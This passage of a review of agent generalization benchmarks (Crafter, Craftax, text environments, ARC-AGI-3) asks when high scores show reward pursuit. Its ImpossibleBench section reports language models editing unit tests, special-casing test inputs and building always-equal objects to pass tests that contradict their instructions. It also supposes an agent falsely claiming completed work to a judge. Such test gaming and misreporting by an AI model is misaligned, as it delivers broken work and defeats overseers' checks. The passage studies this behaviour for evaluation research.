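Because the score counts training episodes, it measures how fast an agent learns as well as how well it ends up playing. If an agent never makes a wood pickaxe in the first half of its episodes but makes one in 80% of those in the second half, its success rate is 40%, half that of the finished agent. Hafner's human experts had the instructions and several hours of practice before their 100 recorded games, so comparing their score with an agent's sets trained people against an agent that is still learning.

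The generator varies the terrain and the positions of objects and creatures. The list of achievements, the recipes for tools and the look of each object stay the same. Skeletons always live in caves, and an agent always needs a table before it can make a pickaxe. High success rates show that an agent can apply these rules on new maps but, as in Procgen, they don't show what it would do if one of the rules changed.

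### Scores from 2021 to 2025

The original agents scored far below humans. Rainbow learns to estimate the value of each action, while the Dreamer agents learn a model of the game and train inside it.

| Player | Training steps | Score | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | 1.6% | 2.1 |
| Rainbow (2021 baseline) | 1 million | 4.3% | 5.0 |
| PPO (2021 baseline) | 1 million | 4.6% | 4.2 |
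| DreamerV2 (2021 baseline) | 1 million | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| DreamerV3, largest version | 10 million | 39.6% | 15.4 |
| EMERALD (2025) | 10 million | 58.1% | 16.8 |
| Human experts | – | 50.5% | 14.3 |

Rainbow and PPO rank in opposite order in the last two columns, as agents A and B did. Rainbow collected a sapling in 97.4% of episodes and PPO in 66.7%, but PPO mined stone in 3.0% and Rainbow in 0.2%. The differences in both columns are small, though, and Hafner computed the returns from only the last 100,000 steps of training.

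Tuning closed some of the gap to human play. Stanić and colleagues raised PPO's score at 1 million steps from 4.6% to 10.3% by changing a few settings. After 20 million steps, their best PPO agent scored 30.5% and had unlocked each achievement at least occasionally, except collecting a diamond.

Burchi and Timofte (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, describe EMERALD, whose learned model of the game keeps small details, such as diamonds and arrows, that DreamerV3's model tends to lose. They report that EMERALD was the first agent to beat the human experts' score within 10 million steps, though later work may have passed it. They measured the individual success rates over 256 evaluation episodes after training, which makes the comparison with practised humans fairer.

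DreamerV3 had already beaten the human experts on return while scoring well below them. It never made an iron tool or collected a diamond in the evaluation, but it completed easy achievements more reliably than the experts, such as placing a plant, which it did in 97.0% of episodes and they did in 24.0%. EMERALD made an iron pickaxe in 41.5% of episodes, compared with 26.0% for the experts, but collected a diamond in only 0.5%, compared with their 12.0%. If EMERALD collected diamonds as often as the experts and its other results stayed the same, its score would rise by about 6 points and its return by about 0.1.

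*CrafterDojo* (2025) presents a set of research tools for Crafter and reports that its trained policy consistently outperformed a human expert across all 22 achievements.

### Craftax

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) presents Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that runs about 250 times faster. In it, a PPO agent completed 1 billion steps in 51 minutes and averaged 90% of the maximum return. This isn't equivalent to a Crafter score of 90%, because an agent that always unlocked 20 of the 22 achievements and never the other two would earn 91% of the achievement reward but score only 65%.

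The full Craftax is a much larger game, with nine floors of caves, dungeons and monsters and 65 achievements. In early experiments, each achievement was worth 1 point, and agents learned to stay out of the dungeons because they usually died there quickly. Matthews and colleagues therefore made achievements worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points according to difficulty, for a maximum of 226. Researchers report the reward as a percentage of this maximum, so a result of 20% means about 45 points from any combination of achievements.

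The main benchmark allows 1 billion steps, and a smaller one allows 1 million. In the 2024 experiments, PPO with memory did best at 1 billion steps, mastering most of the basic achievements and some intermediate ones. No agent made progress on the harder ones, and training for 10 billion steps barely helped. One of the researchers, who knew the rules well, needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run.

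*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) says that no existing method has solved the benchmark. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reports that, as far as its authors know, trained agents have reached only the game's first four floors. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) introduces RePPO and tests it after 1 billion steps, with 100 evaluation episodes for each of five training runs. RePPO was competitive with agents that receive extra reward for exploring or for varying their actions, without needing such bonuses itself.

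Craftax, like Crafter, tests agents on new worlds from the ordinary generator. Matthews and Beukman's team thinks this may partly explain why methods that choose or edit training levels, such as PLR and ACCEL, helped little. Only one version of PLR clearly beat training on random levels. The edited levels could also make agents look better than they were. Agents trained with one version of ACCEL, which swaps squares of the map, collected diamonds in more than 30% of their edited training worlds but in only 7% of ordinary ones. The edits may have put useful materials closer to the start.

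### New appearances and scarcer resources

Stanić and colleagues built 15 variants of Crafter in which the test worlds come from a different distribution. They trained agents for 1 million steps, with ten runs for each condition.

The first group of variants changes how objects look. Trees, cows, zombies, stones, coal and skeletons each have four appearances. One is common in training, and the test worlds contain only the other three. The table shows the scores of an agent with memory and of an "object-centric" agent, which divides the picture into patches and learns which to attend to.

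| Share of each test appearance in training | Agent with memory, training | Agent with memory, test | Object-centric agent, training | Object-centric agent, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 11.5% | 11.4% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| 2% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 10.5% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 11.9% | 8.2% | 10.3% | 9.3% |
| 0% | 10.7% | 5.8% | 11.1% | 8.0% |

The scores typically vary by about 1 point between runs, so only the larger differences are meaningful. An agent that had never seen the test appearances lost up to 46% of its score. Showing the agent each of these appearances just 1% of the time in training recovered a good part of the loss, much as training on a few levels with a moved coin helped in CoinRun.

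The agents probably scored lower because they did not recognise the new objects. Stanić and colleagues say that agents facing only unfamiliar objects relied on luck or on things that still looked the same, such as water and iron. Fourteen of the 22 achievements depend on wood, directly or through a tool, so an agent that no longer recognises trees would lose most of its score even if it was still trying to unlock everything it used to. The success rate for each achievement could test this explanation. The rate for drinking water should stay about the same, while the rates for collecting wood and the achievements that depend on it should fall sharply.

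The second group changes how many objects there are. The easiest worlds have about 764 trees and 3 zombies, and the hardest have 52 trees and 60 zombies. When agents went from the easiest worlds to the hardest, the standard PPO agent's score fell from 14.6% to 3.0% and the object-centric agent's from 17.8% to 4.9%. But surviving among 60 zombies is harder for any agent, so the drop isn't due to poor generalization alone.

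A better comparison is with an agent that trained in the test conditions. The object-centric agent trained in the easiest worlds dropped from 18.6% to 12.8% in ordinary Crafter, a gap of 5.8 points. Agents of the same type trained in ordinary Crafter scored only 11.1% there, so the agent with the large gap was the better player, perhaps because plentiful resources let it practise the later steps more often. Agents trained in ordinary worlds mostly scored higher in the easier test worlds than in training, which gives them a negative gap.

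Neither group of variants changes what earns reward. The agent earns 1 point the first time it collects wood, no matter what the trees look like or how many there are.

### Achievements or a routine

An agent can unlock some achievements without pursuing them. In Hafner's experiments, an agent that chose its actions at random unlocked "wake up" in 93.6% of episodes, slightly more often than DreamerV2, and collected a sapling in 50.2%. These achievements are like the coins that an agent hits by accident in CoinRun. But the random agent never reached the deeper achievements of mining stone or making a stone tool.

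A flexible routine such as "find a tree, collect wood, place a table, make a pickaxe, look for stone" works on every map because the recipes never change, whereas a fixed list of button presses would fail in a new world. *CrafterDojo* describes C-VPT, a model pretrained on 18,000 episodes of recorded play. Its success rates were largely comparable to a human expert's, with lower rates only for collecting saplings and eating plants. Copying behaviour is evidently enough to unlock most achievements, so high success rates alone don't show that an agent is pursuing the reward.

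Without further training, an ordinary Crafter agent can't be tested by changing which achievements earn reward and seeing whether its behavior changes. Its only input is the picture, so a fixed policy can't detect that the rewards have changed. In the CoinRun test, the agent could at least see the coin in its new place.

A fairer test would separate an achievement from the visible sign that usually goes with it. Stanić and colleagues found that agents use the display of their tools and supplies as a kind of notepad. When the researchers removed the display, the score of a PPO agent without memory fell from 10.3% to 6.9%. A test could start an episode with a wood pickaxe already in the display. Making another would still earn the point, because the agent hasn't yet made one in that episode. An agent that only tries to fill its display would not make another, while an agent with memory could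 in principle know that the achievement was still available.

Craftax includes some changes of this kind. It shuffles the effects of its coloured potions every episode, so an agent that habitually drinks the red one will sometimes be harmed. An agent does better if it finds out what each colour does and acts on that.

There is more evidence about changes of reward during training. In Craftax, the stronger agents defeated fewer zombies as training went on, and the agent with memory, which earned the most reward, defeated the fewest. Zombies live only on the surface, and these agents were giving up less valuable achievements there for more valuable ones underground. The agent with memory also ignored the achievement for eating a plant, one of the hardest in Crafter. Training had moved the agents' behaviour towards the achievements that gave the most reward, but that doesn't show whether a trained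 agent would adjust if the values changed again.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *From Laws to Motivation*, changed the reward in Crafter. PPO agents rewarded for health and for valid first attempts at each action scored 9.7% after 4 million steps, and 12.3% when they also lost half a point for first trying an action without meeting its requirements. The paper reports a score of 0.9% for an agent rewarded only for health, which it describes as focused on survival. However, it lists zero training steps for that agent, so the score is weak evidence of what an agent learns from such a reward.

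None of these studies changed which achievements earned reward at test time, though others may have. The closest is CraftaxGC, a version of Craftax that Matthews and colleagues built in 2026. It gives the agent one of 512 goals, such as having five pieces of wood, standing next to a furnace or reaching a certain dungeon level. When the agent reaches its goal, it gets another in the same world. The reward always matches the stated goal, as in XLand, and success is measured on the same goals used in training.

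Even here, an agent can reach a goal without pursuing it. An agent collecting wood for a table may reach the goals "four pieces" and "five pieces" on the way. The training method in the 2026 paper makes use of this by learning about all 512 goals from every step, whichever goal the agent was given. In the full game, this worked far better than learning only from the given goal. But these accidental successes also inflate the success rate as a measure of pursuit. An experimenter could correct for them by measuring how often the agent reaches each goal when told to, then subtracting how often it reaches that goal in the same worlds when told to do something else.

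## Language-model agents in unseen task environments

A Crafter agent must learn from its reward what to achieve, but a language-model agent usually gets its task in words, as SIMA 2 does. A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A program turns the model into an agent by showing it the task and the current situation as text. The model writes a command, such as "open the fridge", and the program carries it out and sends back the result.

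Reinforcement fine-tuning trains such a model further by rewarding it for completing tasks. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of all the attempts and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Training makes the commands in above-average attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that task.

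### Five text environments

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the benefits of this training generalize. The team fine-tuned two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in five environments: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (a simulated shopping site), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting Minecraft items) and BabyAI (a grid world).

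The study has three parts. In the first, the model trains on easy tasks and is tested on hard ones in the same environment, or the reverse. In the second, it trains in one environment and is tested in the other four. In the third, it trains in several environments in turn, and the team checks what it gains and forgets.

Changing the task difficulty between training and testing did little harm. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Changing the environment mattered much more. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's results before and after training in ALFWorld.

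| Test environment | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 13.19 | 91.81 | +78.62 |
| TextCraft | 14.50 | 24.88 | +10.38 |
| WebShop | 15.30 | 21.86 | +6.56 |
| BabyAI | 61.83 | 64.68 | +2.85 |
| SearchQA | 23.66 | 23.50 | −0.16 |

The average gain in the four unseen environments was 4.91 points. This training run was the most lopsided of the study's ten, but the others show the same pattern. Averaged over all five training environments, the gain in unseen ones was 3.32 points for the smaller model and 3.44 for the larger. The test sets have only 90 to 400 tasks each, so individual differences of a few points may be partly due to chance.

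Xi and colleagues call the 78.62 points a "held-in" gain, although they measured it on a separate set of 200 test tasks. In Procgen, the equivalent score would count as held-out return, because the tasks are new and the environment is the same.

The gain is much larger in the training environment, probably because much of what a model can learn in ALFWorld is how ALFWorld works. The environment accepts only commands in the right form and returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid one. A model that starts at 13% can improve a lot by learning the right commands, but those commands are useless on a shopping site. Xi and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to differences in background knowledge, observations and commands. They found ALFWorld and SearchQA the hardest environments to transfer into, and they attribute this to strict checking and sparse feedback.

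Some skills did carry over. Training in SearchQA raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07. In the paper's example, the untrained model pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search box, while the trained model searched for the key details.

Training in BabyAI instead lowered the same model's WebShop score to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the model came to depend on the list. If so, the list resembles the scoreboard in Sonic, a cue that was always present in training. The WebShop instructions still specified what to buy, so this looks like a capability failure rather than a wrong goal. However, Xi and colleagues inferred the dependence from the model's behaviour. Training in a version of BabyAI without the list would test the explanation directly.

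The experiments with several environments are more encouraging. A model trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.50 in TextCraft, slightly more than the 80.88 of a model trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score barely changed. But training in BabyAI was harmful even as a second stage, reducing the WebShop score of a model trained in TextCraft from 38.30 to 23.00.

### Realism and the meaning of "unseen"

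*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that two properties of a training environment correlate strongly with how well training transfers to other environments: how much information the agent has to process in each state, and how much planning the tasks require. Realism and similarity of wording mattered less. For example, training on Sokoban, a simple box-pushing puzzle, helped more in the science environment SciWorld than training in the more realistic ALFWorld did.

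*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) argues for realistic environments. Corecraft simulates the customer support department of a fictional seller of computer parts, with over 2,500 records and 23 software tools. Mehta and colleagues split its tasks at random into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. After one pass through the training tasks, the language model GLM 4.6 passed 36.76% of the test tasks, up from 25.37% before training.

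The test tasks were new, but the company, its products, its policies and its tools were the same as in training. For instance, one of the search tools returns at most ten results per call and doesn't indicate when it has left some out. A model that learns to request the next page will do better on held-out tasks in this company, but the habit may or may not help elsewhere.

Mehta and colleagues therefore also tested the model on benchmarks from outside Corecraft. Its score rose from 91.0% to 95.5% on a test of making several software calls at once, and from 68.7% to 76.1% on customer service tasks for another simulated retailer. On Toolathlon, which has 108 long tasks in 32 applications, it rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, and the number of tasks the model completed in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. These results are better evidence of transfer than those on the held-out tasks, especially the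 Toolathlon results, because much of the work in that benchmark is unrelated to customer support.

These results don't show that realism was the cause, because Mehta and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on simpler or less realistic tasks. They leave that experiment to future work. They work at Surge AI, which makes Corecraft.

*SEED* (2026) reports its results on the ALFWorld Unseen test under the heading "cross-domain generalization", which can be misleading because all six categories tested are household tasks within ALFWorld. Its method raised the average success rate from 70.9% with ordinary GRPO to 86.2%, a result more comparable to Xi and colleagues' 78.62 than to their 4.91.

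### Vision-language models on Procgen

Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models built for other purposes on Procgen, whose games had until then mostly been used to test agents trained on them. Their benchmark, MultiNet v0.2, covers two general models that accept images, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and three robot-control models, OpenVLA, Pi0 Base and Pi0 FAST. None of them was trained on Procgen for the test, so the games and their controls were new to the models, as well as the levels.

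Guruprasad and colleagues tested the models on recordings of trained agents, using 10% of the episodes from each of the 16 games. At each step, a model received the picture and a description of the task and predicted the next action, but it did not play the game. The benchmark measures how often the prediction matched the recorded move, so it yields no return. Jumping one step later than the recorded agent counts as an error even if it works just as well. In CoinRun, a model could match many of the recorded moves by going right, whether or not its predictions depended on the coin.

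The scores were very low. Guruprasad and colleagues rely mainly on macro recall, which is the share of the expert's uses of each action that the model predicted, averaged over all actions. A model that always predicts the action "right" gets 100% for that action and zero for the rest, so with $K$ actions its macro recall is $1/K$. Most of these games have nine or ten actions, which gives 11% or 10%.

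OpenVLA, the best of the five, typically scored 9% to 12%, about what a model would get by always repeating one action. Guruprasad and colleagues credit the robot models' architecture for their generally better results, but these scores are too close to chance to rank designs. OpenVLA most often predicted doing nothing, partly because the conversion from robot movements to game controls puts that action in the middle of its range.

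GPT-4.1 had the opposite bias. It correctly predicted 40% of the expert's moves to the right but only about 1% of several other actions. Guruprasad and colleagues connect this to the many Procgen games in which the player progresses to the right. Such a bias would be easiest to mistake for skill in CoinRun. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a later version of MultiNet, which adds tasks such as robot control and tool use and tests GPT-5.

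| Test | What the model trained on | What was new | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, same environment | Tasks in that environment | Tasks | Performance over eight attempts |
| Xi and colleagues, other environments | Tasks in one environment | Environments, commands and feedback | Performance over eight attempts |
| Corecraft, held-out tasks | 1,000 tasks in one company | 150 tasks in the same company | Tasks that meet every criterion |
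| Corecraft, outside benchmarks | 1,000 tasks in one company | Tasks, data and tools | Each benchmark's own measure |
| MultiNet v0.2 | Web data or robot recordings | Games and their controls | Agreement with recorded moves |

### ARC-AGI-3: games without a stated goal

In all these tests the agent learns its task from a description. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a set of games without one. The only information in the prompt is that the agent is playing a game and should win. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and its controls are up to five keys, an undo button and cell selection. It must work out both the rules and the aim.

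People design the games by hand, without a procedural generator like Procgen's. The designers require each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set, and they exclude letters, numbers and recognisable symbols. Each game is a series of levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

Agents rarely succeed by accident in these games, unlike in CoinRun, where they reach many coins that way. The designers set a limit of one win per 10,000 random attempts at a level, although they allow some luck on the introductory levels. A game qualified only if at least two of ten people who had never seen it completed every level.

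The score compares the agent's number of actions with a person's. If a fairly efficient first-time human player needs $h_l$ actions for level $l$ and the agent needs $a_l$, the level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,$$

with zero for a level the agent doesn't complete. A game's score is an average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so 100% is the most an agent can earn. (The accompanying text puts the maximum for one level at 115%, but the formula as printed squares the cap and allows 132%.)

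The number of completed levels is more informative than the official score for judging whether an agent has found the goal. In a hypothetical game with five levels, an agent that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as the human scores $(1/2)^2 = 25\%$. An agent that matches the human on the first three levels and never completes the fourth scores $(1+2+3)/15 = 40\%$. The first agent scores lower even though it has evidently found out how to win all five levels.

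Even when an agent completes every level, some ambiguity remains about its goal. An agent might believe it must reach the blue square when the game requires it to reach the square farthest from the start. If these are the same square on every level, an agent with either belief will complete the game. The designers could distinguish the two beliefs by building a final level where the blue square is not the farthest one, much as moving the coin distinguishes between possible goals in CoinRun.

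### The hidden games and the scores in 2026

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the public games. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so practising on the public set should help a model little on them.

Earlier evidence supports this precaution. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that the eight systems scored on both public and semi-private puzzles did 5 to 38 percentage points worse on the semi-private ones. The ARC Prize Foundation also noticed a Gemini model using the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, apparently learned from training data, when the prompt hadn't mentioned the code or the benchmark. Outsiders have to infer which tasks are really unseen for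 a commercial language model, whereas researchers using Procgen know exactly which levels an agent trained on.

The Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score can mean. More elaborate software can help on some games but not others. With software from researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but stayed at 0.0% on another.

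When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. The Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Competition entries must run offline on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists a score of 16.53 on the hidden competition games. This score is hard to compare with Astra's result because the games are different and competition entries have far less computing power.

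### One model under two harnesses

Astra has a second score of 99.9% on the same semi-private games. The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. The Standard harness carries forward notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that earlier work stays available.

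OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining the reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

More reasoning per move doesn't explain the gap between Astra's scores under the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than under the Standard harness at maximum effort. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW adds that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

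The 62.7% score is the one to compare with other models' scores, because the Standard harness treats every company's model alike. The 99.9% score better describes what the model can do with a good memory, which may well be available to its customers. In the launch paper, the Foundation planned to use no harness for official scores, but its leaderboard now lists results under both harnesses. The launch set-up resembled the Standard harness in carrying each of the model's replies forward to the next turn, but the two may not be identical.

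Keshari's Miner agents likewise scored very differently on the same levels depending on how they picked their actions. A held-out score therefore reflects the whole system. The 37 points that Astra lost under the Standard harness are most likely a failure of capability, because the model forgot or failed to note something it needed. But in a game with no stated goal, the model can forget the goal itself. We can't tell from the score alone whether an agent no longer knows what wins or knows but has lost track of the rules, though its notes might show which.

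Makers of customised harnesses report that weaker models can score just as high with them. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own software. This is a vendor's claim about its product, and the score was presumably measured on the public games, since the others are not generally available.

Live Science also reports ARC Prize's caution that closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the open-endedness of the real world. The games also simplify scoring. The goal is to complete a level, and the game detects completion without error, whereas the scoring in most real tasks can be wrong.

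### ImpossibleBench: tests that contradict the instructions

In programming tasks, a written specification describes what the code should do, and unit tests score the code by running it and checking its output. An agent that follows the specification will usually earn the same score as one that does whatever passes the tests.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates passing the tests from following the specification. It uses 103 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and 349 from SWE-bench, which is built from bugs in real software. A language model altered the tests so that they contradict the specification. One puzzle asks for a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have equally many even and odd digits. Between 10 and 20, two numbers divisible by 3 qualify (12 and 18), but the altered test passes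 only if the function returns 3.

A "one-off" change replaces one expected answer, while a "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a second that requires a different answer to the same question. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues checked that the known correct solution failed the altered tests, and discarded the tasks where it passed.

The agents can read and edit the tests. Their instructions are to give the specification priority, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they find a flaw. An agent that passes the tests has therefore broken its instructions. These tasks are what the maze experiments call distinguishing levels, with the tests as the proxy and the specification as the goal.

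| Hypothetical agent | Ordinary task | Impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the specification | Passes | Fails |
| Does whatever passes the tests | Passes | Passes |
| Can't program well enough for either | Fails | Fails |

A model should fail an impossible task, but it can also fail because it lacks skill. Zhong and colleagues therefore also report each model's score on the original tasks.

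GPT-5, the strongest model they tested on the originals, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. Its rate depended heavily on the circumstances:

| Altered tasks | Conditions | Passed by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Option to hand the task to a person | 9% |
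| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 1% |

The models passed in several ways. Some edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or that counted its own calls and returned a different answer the second time. GPT-5 once created an object that evaluated as equal to any piece of text, which satisfied two contradictory tests. Claude models mostly edited the tests, whereas GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

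Stronger models generally passed more impossible tasks, though the newer Claude models passed fewer than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models exploited the tests more often on tasks that had been easy in their original form. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code.

The models' behaviour in the one-off tasks may be defensible, because a programmer who finds a test that disagrees with a vague specification may reasonably decide that the test shows what the customer wanted. Claude Opus 4.1 gave a reason like this in one case, saying that its code kept the software compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues say they can't tell whether that was a rationalisation or a misunderstanding. The defence is much weaker for conflicting tests, because no ordinary function can satisfy both. GPT-5's lower rate on those tasks fits this distinction,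 but conflicting tests may also be harder to exploit.

Hiding the tests brought the rate of test exploitation close to zero. This is a good precaution, although it lowers performance on ordinary tasks somewhat. But it is weak evidence of what a model would pursue, since a model can hardly tailor its code to a test it can't see. Giving models the option to hand the task over is more informative. GPT-5 could still exploit the tests just as easily, but its rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much of the exploitation by GPT-5 and o3 therefore did not come from a fixed preference for passing.

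Inspecting the agent's work helps, but not reliably. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to review records of successful exploits. The models caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

### The scored reward and the intended task

Unlike in CoinRun, where the reward was right but the agent followed something else, the agent here may follow the score exactly when the score is wrong. If reward pursuit means tracking what is rewarded when that changes, then an agent that passes an impossible task is pursuing the reward very well, because it has noticed that the tests now require something different and has adjusted. An agent that does what its designers want would fail those tests.

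Moving the coin in CoinRun can't show this difference, because the reward still matches the designers' intention. Showing it requires a case where the scoring departs from that intention. Zhong and colleagues built such cases on purpose, but they can also arise by accident. In Corecraft, a language-model judge reads the agent's final response and gives a reward equal to the share of criteria the response meets. If an agent falsely claimed to have processed a return and the judge accepted the claim, the agent would earn reward for it. Its score on held-out tasks could also rise if the same judge marked them. Checking the simulated company's records would expose the false claim.

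Corecraft's reward also differs from its headline pass rate in a more benign way, because it gives partial credit. A response that meets nine of ten criteria earns a reward of 0.9 in training but counts as a failure in the pass rate. A model could therefore earn substantially more reward without passing any more tasks.

*ImpossibleBench* measures whether a model follows the score or the instructions in the task at hand. A model that exploits tests may have been rewarded for passing tests during training, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because it tests finished models and the companies that make them don't disclose all the rewards they used.

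The rates in *ImpossibleBench* are for models from 2025. OpenAI built a different test for its more recent GPT-6 Astra announcement, in which a model is given a difficult or impossible task that may lead it to go beyond what it is allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. These are the developer's own results. The test also measures whether a model stays within an authorised target, not how it responds to contradictory tests, so Astra's rate on *ImpossibleBench* could be quite different. The zero rate is also hard to interpret without a measure of task success, because a model that gave up immediately would get the same result.

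## What the cases share, and when a high score shows reward pursuit

Each suite changes some things between training and testing and keeps others the same, so a high score can rule out only explanations that depend on what changed. In the table, "target" means whatever earns the reward.

| Suite or test | What varies | What stays constant | Is the goal stated? | Does the target move? | What a high score excludes |
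|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen, ordinary levels | Layout, graphics, positions of objects | The kind of object that earns reward | No, apart from Plunder's sign | In Maze, but not in CoinRun | Memorised levels |
| CoinRun with the coin moved | Layout and the coin's position | The coin's appearance | No | Yes | Only going right |
| KAGE-Bench | One visual feature | Physics, and reward for moving forwards | No | No | Dependence on that visual feature |
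| Maze games with rare revealing levels | Layout, and the place of the cheese or the number of keys | Appearance of objects | No | Yes, in distinguishing levels | Going to the corner or dish, or hoarding keys |
| XLand | Worlds, games and other players | The match between stated goal and reward | Yes | Yes, along with the stated goal | Pursuing the same object in every game |
| Crafter and Craftax | Maps | The achievements and most rules | No | Only its place on the map | Memorised maps |
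| Text environments | Tasks, and in some tests the whole environment | The match between instruction and score | Yes | Yes, along with the instruction | Memorised solutions to training tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Rules and aims | Completing levels counts as winning | No | Yes, between games | A routine that fits only one game |
| ImpossibleBench | Unit tests, which contradict the specification | The instruction to follow the specification | Yes | Yes, away from the stated goal | Following the specification |

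Most test environments do not change what earns reward from level to level. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* classifies 55 environments by what differs between their levels. The starting state, which includes the layout, varies in 42 of them, the appearance in 29 and the dynamics in 19. The reward function varies in 20, always along with something else.

An experimenter can test reward pursuit without changing the reward function. For example, moving the coin in CoinRun changes only the starting state, because the agent gets 10 points for the coin wherever it is.

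### Four premises

A high score is good evidence that an agent pursues its reward if four premises hold:

1. The agent scores high on unseen levels.
2. On some of those levels, a policy that followed a plausible proxy would score lower.
3. The test includes enough of these levels, and reports them separately, for the difference to show.
4. The agent scores well above what luck or accidental reward would give it.

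It follows that the agent's behaviour tracks the reward within the space of levels tested, at least as far as those proxies are concerned.

In symbols, let $D_P$ be the levels on which following the proxy $P$ costs reward. Let $\pi$ be the agent, $\pi_P$ an equally skilled policy that follows the proxy, and $\pi_0$ the same agent with the target hidden from it. If $V_R$ is the average return, the premises require

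$$V_R(\pi, D_P) \gg \max\{V_R(\pi_P, D_P),\ V_R(\pi_0, D_P)\}.$$

CoinRun agents with enough training levels, the final XLand agent and the best Crafter agents all do well in unseen environments, but the vision-language models that researchers tried on Procgen did not. A low score doesn't support the claim that an agent pursues its reward, but it doesn't rule it out either, because an agent that can't make sense of the image also scores low, as many did in KAGE-Bench.

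Inferring reward pursuit from a high score assumes that an agent pursuing a proxy would score lower. This assumption fails on ordinary CoinRun levels, where going right always leads to the coin. In Procgen's ordinary Maze, the generator scatters the cheese, so an agent that heads for the corner would score lower, but one that seeks the cheese's colour would not. In XLand, an agent pursuing any fixed target would score lower, but scores can't distinguish following the goal description from following the reward. Scores in Crafter's ordinary worlds don't distinguish an agent that pursues achievements from one that works through a learned routine.

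Even a level that Abdel Sadek and colleagues would class as distinguishing may not reveal that an agent is pursuing the proxy, because a mouse that heads for the corner can get the cheese on the way.

**The test needs enough revealing levels, and their results should be reported separately.** When the coin is placed randomly, so many levels are revealing that the difference shows even in an average. But if only one level in a thousand is revealing, a test of 500 random levels will probably include none. XLand's percentile scores are better than a single average because they show the agent's worst games. However, they sort games by score, so they don't show which proxy might have caused a failure.

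In CoinRun, an agent that moves right at random collects more than half of the moved coins, so only a score well above that is evidence that an agent pursues the coin. Langosco and colleagues report that even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed the moved coin less often than their invisible-coin baseline did. Shah and colleagues found almost no such difference in their replication. Tracking the reward can be a matter of degree, so the size of the margin over the baseline matters.

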